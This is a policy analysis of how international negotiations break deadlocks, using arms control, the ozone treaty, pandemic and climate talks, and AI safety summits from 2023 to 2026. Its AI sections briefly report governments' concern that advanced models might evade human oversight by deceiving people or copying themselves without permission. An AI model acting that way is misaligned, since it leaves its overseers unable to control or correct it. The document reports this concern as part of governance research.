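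Biology makes both problems worse. A small laboratory can make a dangerous amount of a pathogen, often with the same equipment that others use to make vaccines. An inspector would have to look closely at legitimate work to find a violation, and might still miss it. Military stocks of chemical weapons are large and harder to hide. In 1992 governments agreed to ban these weapons, with the right to demand an inspection of any suspicious site. No government has ever used that right, so nobody knows how well it would work.

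### Three explanations compared

The table shows the extent to which each case had better monitoring, a narrower subject and improved relations. It includes the 1972 bilateral treaty from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which limited missile launchers. It leaves out the fissile material talks because they never got as far as negotiating inspections.

| Negotiation | Better monitoring | Narrower subject | Better relations | Result |
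|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Not needed | Yes | Slightly | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | For civilian material | Yes | Slightly | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expired |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
| Conventional forces, 1990 | Yes | No | Yes | Abandoned |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Yes | No | Yes | Not in force |
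| Biological weapons, 2001 | No | No | Yes | No agreement |

SALT I is the best evidence that better monitoring helps rivals reach agreement. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and they agreed to limits without inspections. They chose to limit silos and submarines because satellites could see those but not the missiles themselves. However, the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Satellites improved over the same period that the balance became more equal, so this one comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the agreement.

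The ability to monitor compliance was clearly not enough to secure the comprehensive test ban. The 1963 treaty did not have to wait for better monitoring, because negotiators left out underground tests, which they could not monitor.

The evidence for narrowing the subject is more consistent. Four of the five agreements that took effect covered less than the first proposal, and the omitted part was often what needed the most intrusive inspections. The narrower scope also reduced what the agreements achieved. Nuclear tests moved underground, and after SALT I limited launchers, both powers put more warheads on each missile.

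Some writers put political relations before verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problems of verification matter. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that the opposed aims of the United States and its rivals make meaningful arms control impossible. The Baruch Plan fits this view, since neither leader was ready to give up the bomb. But American and Soviet aims were also opposed in 1963, 1968 and 1972, when the two governments reached agreements. Trachtenberg could reply that those agreements were too limited to be meaningful, which is fair to say of SALT I but harsh on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

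Good relations did not guarantee success either. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol when it was on better terms with Russia than at almost any time during the Cold War.

The agreements' later history is further evidence that relations matter. The INF and conventional forces treaties, which let rivals inspect each other's forces, both collapsed as relations worsened, although satellites had kept improving. In 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026. The partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which never required the two powers to inspect each other's weapons, are still in force.

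These cases suggest that rivals who remain hostile can still reach a narrow agreement that each can verify from outside the other's territory. A broad agreement with inspections seems to require better relations too, and may not last if relations worsen. With so few cases, however, any pattern could be a coincidence.

### Agreements that came too late

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, adopted in 1968, came too late to prevent a nuclear arms race, as the 1946 talks were meant to do. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, but by 1959 the two superpowers together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China had all tested weapons by the end of 1964. The treaty could still limit the number of nuclear states.

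The comprehensive test ban came after more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and by then the states that had carried out most of them needed few more. The treaty on conventional forces took effect in 1992, after both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. It still led to the destruction of tens of thousands of heavy weapons, but the war it was meant to make less likely had already become unlikely for other reasons.

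In each case, agreement became easier partly because less was at stake. All these cases count as successes if the forecast is only about whether the parties eventually reach some agreement. But when a technology is changing quickly, it matters just as much whether the agreement comes in time.

### Nuclear history as a guide to AI

Many people who write about governing AI draw on this history. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and concluded that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ. Writers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will not accept rules that lock in the other side's lead.

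This defence justifies using nuclear talks as a source of ideas. Using their base rate to forecast the outcome of AI talks also requires that AI talks face the same obstacles and that these are about as hard to overcome.

Several differences make verification harder for AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides can confirm. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do something harmful. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology can change substantially during a negotiation. As the model shows, a state that can gain a decisive advantage before its rival responds is hard to hold to any deal, however good the monitoring. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that each rival may also misjudge how close the other is to an important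 threshold, citing the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap but capable models.

There may also be no limit to how much a state can gain from better AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI is useful by degrees. One argument in Hatz's review is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other. If each improvement in AI brings a further advantage, the rivals may never reach a similar point.

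Critics can overstate how clear the nuclear case was. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises involved disputes about where peaceful uses ended and dangerous ones began. Governments had to negotiate those limits and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

Inspectors might also be able to check hardware instead of measuring what an AI system does. Training the largest systems takes great numbers of specialized chips, usually in big data centres that inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet but that physical access to data centres can often take their place. A 2023 study of nuclear verification that Hatz reviews concludes that rules based on chips might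 be no harder to verify than past nuclear agreements, if governments prepare the methods in advance. The comparison with uranium has limits, since chips are not radioactive and anyone can copy a finished model.

But access to data centres again raises the problem of exposure, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and a government's military work. A rival's inspectors could learn far more than whether the other side was obeying the rules. The lesson of the INF treaty is to design devices that measure one thing and reveal nothing else. For AI, that might be how many chips are running or how long a training run has lasted. The engineers who built the missile scanner had a much simpler task, because they knew exactly what they were looking for.

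The failure to limit aircraft between the world wars may be a closer parallel for AI than any nuclear treaty, though Zaidi and Dafoe suggest aviation as the next best comparison after nuclear technology. Aircraft, like AI, had huge civilian value, and private firms built them in factories that could also serve the military. States want to restrain a rival's weapons without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology, a general dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception* and that the great powers did not resolve for aircraft.

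The nuclear and naval cases give reason to expect that any first agreement on AI between rivals would be narrow. It would have to cover something each side could check without seeing much else, so it would probably leave out many of the uses that worry people most. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted rules may be more feasible than a single international monopoly.

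## Whether crises and new governments end deadlocks

Many people believe that deadlocks generally end only after a crisis or a change of leader, and some expect the same of rules on AI. Gorbachev, for example, came to power before the INF Treaty. The belief combines three effects: a crisis can make having no deal worse, new evidence can change what governments believe, and a new government may want something different from its predecessor.

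In the earlier example with no possible deal, two states had $100 to divide but needed $110 between them to match their alternatives. If a crisis makes each alternative worth $10 less, they need only $90, which creates a bargaining range $10 wide. They would still need $105, and have no possible deal, if the crisis cost only one of them $5. Evidence that a state's alternative is worse than it thought can have the same effect as a crisis. A new government can value the agreement itself more or less than the last one did, so it can open a bargaining range or close one.

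### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 but could not agree to limit CFCs. They adopted a framework for research and cooperation that, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, contained very little about emissions.

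Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

The ozone hole frightened the public, partly because scientists had expected a slow decline and could not explain it. But when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still debating whether CFCs or natural processes had caused the hole. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", and notes that strong evidence that CFCs were responsible, from aircraft measurements over Antarctica, came almost immediately after the signing.

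They give more weight to DuPont, the American company that dominated the industry. In 1986 two of its scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced that it would support international limits.

DuPont also had commercial reasons. After American curbs on CFC aerosols in the 1970s, producers had too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not switch while cheaper CFCs were freely available.

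American law gave the company and the government another reason to want a treaty. Without one, the courts would probably have forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut CFCs at home, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which draws on declassified records. American producers would then have faced limits that their foreign competitors did not. They had already lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market in this way because of the aerosol ban.

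### How the American position survived

The Reagan administration nearly abandoned its position in 1987. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other officials questioned the science and opposed cutting CFCs by more than 20 percent. In May the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the cost. They estimated that a further 30 percent cut would prevent another 79,000, and it also seemed worth the money.

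On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he sided with the State Department and the EPA on every disputed point. The reason is still unclear. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Secretary of State George Shultz. The National Security Archive adds that the economic study must have mattered and that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration.

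Neither the ozone hole nor the industry's interests alone can explain the treaty. DuPont's CFC business had been struggling for years, yet in the early 1980s the company stopped funding its research on substitutes. It supported limits only after the hole had revived the threat of regulation. But the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union also knew about the hole and still opposed the deeper cut in early 1987. Differences in interests and domestic law better explain why the United States moved first, which it did without a change of president.

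Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also stresses the power of companies, but mainly after 1987, when their progress with substitutes affected how quickly governments could tighten the treaty. New evidence also had more influence then. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

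By late 1986, the largest CFC producer had publicly dropped its opposition to international limits, and the United States had reason to fear having to limit CFCs alone. Both were better signs of a coming agreement than the discovery of the ozone hole, and a forecaster could see them without guessing how much the hole had frightened governments.

### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 was a far more severe crisis, but it led to a weaker result. Governments launched talks on a pandemic agreement in December 2021, while the disease was still spreading widely, and set a deadline of May 2024. By then, negotiators said they had settled 80 percent of their initial disagreements, according to *Global pandemic fears rise as WHO treaty falters*. But they missed the deadline, and the World Health Assembly, made up of WHO's members, gave them another year.

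The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Italy, Iran and the Netherlands among the countries that abstained. The United States had left the talks that January, after Donald Trump returned to office.

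Governments agreed on the rest of the pandemic treaty by leaving the hardest subject to an annex, as Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) explains. They must finish the annex before they can sign the treaty. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and would receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines in return.

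The pandemic gave governments different reasons to want an agreement. Rich countries bought the first vaccines, and poorer ones concluded they could not rely on promises. African countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts with WHO, while the European Union worries that strict terms would discourage research and keep companies from taking part, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

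Companies may also be able to get what they need without the annex. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that in reply to the view that manufacturers can obtain genetic sequences anyway, Pakistan said that finding data somewhere was not the same as timely and lawful access. If that view is right, however, the countries where the companies are based lose little by holding out. During the pandemic, the lack of a deal hurt the countries that waited longest for vaccines much more than those whose companies would have to share vaccines.

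New outbreaks have not settled the dispute. Spain cited outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus when it urged the assembly to complete the annex in May 2026, but governments had already missed their deadline. In September some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Nine rounds since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, and governments plan three more between January and March 2027. Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, has returned to help lead them. COVID-19 persuaded governments to start negotiating, but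 almost seven years after it appeared they still disagree about how to share benefits, which were shared so unequally during the pandemic.

### When a new government leaves

The talks on the Kyoto Protocol's rules recovered after a new American government abandoned the protocol. Representatives of 182 governments had met in The Hague in November 2000 to settle the details, but the talks collapsed on the last day when the European Union and a group led by the United States could not agree on a compromise. *Climate Impasse* (Reiner, 2001) argues that the protocol's vagueness about important definitions had hidden fundamental disagreements.

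President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March. That May, PBS's *The Kyoto Protocol* (2001) reported that talks since The Hague had also faltered and that Europeans and Americans blamed each other. Yet in July, 178 governments meeting in Bonn agreed on the protocol's main rules.

The American departure removed one set of demands but gave the remaining countries more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only if its members accounted for at least 55 percent of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, which left 64 percent. Russia, with about 17 percent, could now block the protocol alone, and Japan and Canada, with a combined 12 percent or so, could block it together.

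The European Union therefore made concessions to them that it had resisted in The Hague, such as letting them count more of the carbon that their forests absorb. The campaign group WWF estimated that the Bonn deal reduced the planned cut in industrialized countries' emissions from 5.2 to 1.8 percent. The protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it, but without the United States, then the largest emitter.

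A new government can thus end a deadlock by leaving, provided that the others can still achieve something without it. The pandemic agreement also followed an American departure, by four months, but this is weaker evidence because the remaining governments had postponed the most contentious subject, which could explain their success just as well.

### Research on new leaders

New leaders can change course more easily because they don't have to defend their predecessors' decisions, and their opponents may distrust them less. In *Beyond negotiation deadlocks*, a chapter of Narlikar's book, Bercovitch and Lutmar (2010) tested this idea on 221 conflicts between states from 1945 to 2000. Negotiation or mediation was more likely to begin when one or both countries had changed leaders, and the relationship was stronger in democracies.

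Like Zartman's theory of ripeness, this finding concerns only the start of talks. It also concerns conflicts between states, most of which involve far fewer governments than a global treaty does.

Other studies disagree about which changes help, though they measure different outcomes. According to PoliSciData's summary of his research on wars between states, Flores found that a new leader in a democracy never made a war more likely to end, and a new leader in an autocracy never made it less likely to end. Both this and Bercovitch and Lutmar's finding could be true, because a new democratic leader could be quick to open talks but no better at concluding them. *Changing horses in midstream* finds that in civil wars a new leader helps only when he or she comes from inside the existing regime.

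New leaders can also make matters worse. A study of rival countries from 1918 to 2007, described by Binghamton University, found that their disputes were more likely to escalate under new democratic leaders from a different party. The researchers suggest that rivals test a new leader, who then acts aggressively to avoid looking weak. A change of government in a mediating country also seems to make mediation in civil wars less effective, according to *How mediator leadership transitions influence mediation effectiveness* (Mehrl and Böhmelt, 2021).

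An average over all new leaders is of little use when a forecaster can find out what a particular leader wants. In 2001 a new American administration rejected both the Kyoto Protocol and the biological weapons protocol within about six months of taking office. In 2009 another new administration agreed to negotiate an arms trade treaty and dropped its predecessor's objection to the fissile material talks.

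### Counting the crises that led nowhere

When a treaty is signed, at least one of the governments involved will nearly always have changed leaders recently. If five governments must agree and each has a 20 percent chance of changing leaders in any year, the chance that at least one will do so within two years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Almost every recovery would therefore follow a change of leader even if leaders made no difference, and almost every lasting deadlock would include one too. The Doha Round, for example, began in 2001 and has continued through four changes of American president, counting Trump's return as one.

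Lieberfeld compares violent conflicts that ended in agreement and finds that a new leader on the government's side often came to power before the agreement. Lieberfeld cautions that new leaders don't inevitably bring negotiations. Because the study covers only conflicts that ended in agreement, it can't show how often a new leader came to power and the conflict continued.

Crises present the same problem. The crises in the table are easy to remember, and each happened while governments were negotiating on a related subject or after their talks had stalled.

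| Crisis | Negotiation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Nuclear test ban | Partial ban in 1963 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Limits on CFCs | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, 1998 | Fissile material | No treaty |
| Floods in Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia, 2000 | Kyoto rules | Collapse the same month, agreement in 2001 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Biological weapons inspections | No agreement |
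| Financial crisis, 2008 | Doha Round | No overall agreement |
| Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, 2026 | Pathogen-sharing annex | No agreement so far |

Only the first two of the seven crises preceded a treaty that people commonly credit to them. Nobody chose these seven at random, so two in seven isn't a reliable estimate of how often crises end deadlocks. A fair test would first list severe crises by some measure, such as deaths or economic losses, and only then check what happened to the related talks.

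The failures do suggest why a crisis may not help. The anthrax letters killed five people a few months after the United States had rejected the biological weapons protocol. They made biological attacks more frightening, but inspectors were still no better at finding a small secret laboratory, and inspections were still as likely to expose American research. By contrast, the threat of regulation after the ozone hole was discovered gave the United States a reason to fear having no treaty.

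## What multilateral talks on AI safety have produced since 2023

Since 2023, governments have held four international summits on AI, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion. None of these has produced a binding safety rule for the most advanced systems. The Council of Europe has adopted a binding treaty on AI, but it mainly concerns human rights and has not entered into force.

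Whether this amounts to failure depends on what governments were trying to achieve. They never set out to write a treaty at the summits, and they promised less on safety at each summit after 2024.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because humans might fail to control them.

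*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains modest promises. Governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also agreed to support a network of researchers and to meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on AI systems and includes no plan to negotiate any.

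Governments largely did what they had promised. The British government told Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, and an interim version appeared before the next summit. Britain had also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States, Japan and Singapore soon created their own.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went furthest on safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*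 (2024) records their "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

A treaty must define what it restricts, so agreed thresholds would have helped anyone drafting one later. But China, which attended the ministers' meeting, did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The most specific safety text of the four summits lacked the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

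Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East made separate voluntary commitments in Seoul. The UK government said the companies would take advice from governments when deciding at what point to consider a risk unmanageable.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued in Paris in February 2025, includes no thresholds and does not mention the plan to develop them. In it, governments praised the first two summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Most of the text concerns access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use. A footnote in the French presidency's version limits the statement to civil uses.

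Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused. The statement contained almost no safety rules, so it is hard to read either refusal as a rejection of such rules.

Both countries endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Russia and 83 others. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Its passage on security recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentions a shared collection of tools and best practices, also voluntary.

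Companies also made new commitments in New Delhi. The first was to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

| Summit | Countries endorsing (the EU joined all four) | US | UK | China | Main commitment on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together and develop national policies |
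| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | Nothing new on advanced models |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognize voluntary security measures |

The wording changed as much as the commitments, mainly because the later texts dropped the warnings. The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration also omits the word "safety" but uses "voluntary" ten times. Economic benefits were on the agenda from the start, and the Bletchley declaration opens with them.

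One reason summit plans can lapse is that each host chooses the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the summits still have only informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat, although governments have announced hosts through 2028. So when a host loses interest in a plan, as seems to have happened with the Seoul thresholds, there are no permanent staff to continue it.

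The later summits also included many more countries, most of which do not build advanced models and have more reason to worry about being left behind. Before a UN meeting in 2026, organizers asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks of participation so that wider involvement does not crowd out work on frontier AI.

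### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. It also recommended a regular policy dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework. That month governments promised to create both, and the General Assembly approved them by consensus in August 2025. Neither covers military uses of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

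The panel has 40 members and a three-year term. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

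According to the panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. An agreement that left out the United States would miss most of the computing power it was meant to cover. On this measure, the United States is a blocking state under any voting rule. China probably is too, because the United States is unlikely to accept limits that its main rival does not.

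The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. Governments have to decide what to do with that evidence, and their first opportunity was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. IISD (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

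The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the meeting. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). A chairs' summary records a discussion and does not commit any government to act.

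The most concrete idea from Geneva was to connect the many existing AI initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Costa Rica suggested that by 2027 countries could share basic terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours this approach but accepts that it cannot bind the United States or China. Common definitions would still save time if those two governments later negotiated. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the last session the General Assembly has authorized so far.

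### What the United States and China want

The American government has objected to the idea of governing AI globally as well as to particular rules. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and that China was gaining influence over them.

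The administration would rather spread American technology, and American standards with it. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on the opportunities of AI. CSIS thought Kratsios's speech suggested that the administration had doubts about voluntary agreements as well as binding ones. But the United States has since endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it seems willing to sign voluntary texts that promote the use of AI and do not restrict companies.

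China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, took the opposite position in the same debate. He called for countries to develop norms and standards by consensus, and criticized "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on technology exports. China argued that every country should have a say, so that AI governance did not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its action plan of July 2025 makes the United Nations the main forum.

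China is also building a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later, and no Western country has joined. Chinese officials describe the organization as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and the government says it wants to help other countries develop their own AI. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

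China has consistently supported international talks on AI since Bletchley, but this is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own developers. A government risks little by supporting rules that another government is sure to block, as with the fissile material treaty. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' proposal to define severe risks.

### The Council of Europe convention

On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. China did not take part in the negotiations, but the European Union and 11 non-member states did, including the United States and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

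Governments that join must make sure the design, use and retirement of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide legal remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and have a process for assessing and managing risks. Under Article 16, they must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they judge incompatible with these principles, though the article doesn't list any such uses.

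The exemptions in Article 3 matter most for advanced AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model largely outside the treaty. Yet some of the dangers ministers described in Seoul, such as a model evading oversight, could arise before the model is released.

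Governments must apply the treaty to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but can choose how to deal with other private companies. Norway and the European Union have said they will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. Since companies build most advanced AI, the treaty's effect would depend heavily on these choices.

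The convention had 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

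The Council of Europe convention shows that governments, including the United States, can negotiate a binding text on AI. They did so partly by leaving out defence, national security and most unreleased systems, much as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. But the test ban still prohibited tests that its members were carrying out, and it is less clear what the convention would stop.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

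The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to discuss human control of AI again. In September 2026 he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he said that AI systems able to improve themselves without human direction would be "a dangerous tipping point", and called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control.

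The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

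Most of these aims are familiar. The Bletchley declaration encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities, and the ministers in Seoul endorsed human oversight and outside evaluation. An agreement on these aims that included both the United States and China would be new. Both belong to the G20, and in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) considers their support necessary.

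The G20 usually produces political statements, not treaties, and Burnham's office has not said whether the compact would be binding. The group's most recent work on AI, the *AI Prosperity Compact* issued under the American presidency in September 2026, also has a different focus, with voluntary objectives on adopting AI and preparing workers for it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had earlier asked the G20 for a global compact with human oversight and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Neither principle appears in the declaration from India's own summit.

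Burnham also faces American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to a Politico report that Enikos summarized in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The ozone talks suggest that passing domestic law first can work better, since the prospect of limits at home gave the United States a reason to want a treaty. A British law would put much less pressure on others because few of the leading AI companies are British, but by waiting Britain gives up the pressure it could apply.

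### Whether a negotiation has begun

No multilateral forum has yet had a mandate to negotiate binding safety rules for advanced AI. The summits produced declarations, and the UN Dialogue is for discussion. The Council of Europe had a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and completed it, but the treaty was about human rights. The talks on autonomous weapons now have a mandate to draft an instrument, but it would cover only weapons and may not be binding.

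The Seoul plan for risk thresholds came closest to being a stalled negotiation. It had a specific subject and a deadline, which passed without an agreement. But the ministers had promised only to develop proposals, and nobody had proposed making the thresholds binding.

The multilateral talks on AI safety have had no deadline for a binding agreement, so they are not a stalled negotiation. They are closer to the talks on competition policy, in which governments discussed for years whether to negotiate.

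Governments warned of catastrophic harm from AI in 2023 but three years later have not agreed to negotiate. This could be a worse sign than a missed deadline, because a stalled negotiation at least shows that governments once wanted an agreement enough to begin, and it often leaves a draft. The AI talks have produced no draft treaty, and one government whose agreement is necessary has openly opposed global rules. The 59 percent base rate for stalled negotiations cannot be applied directly to these talks, because governments would first have to agree to negotiate.

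Governments have sometimes moved quickly from a scientific panel to a treaty. They created the UN's scientific panel on climate change in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. The General Assembly opened formal negotiations that December, and governments adopted a framework convention in May 1992. The climate panel's report suggested what a convention might contain, while the AI panel's chairs have declined to recommend policies. The larger difference is political, because the United States was willing to negotiate a climate convention even though it resisted binding emissions targets, whereas it has rejected global governance of AI altogether.

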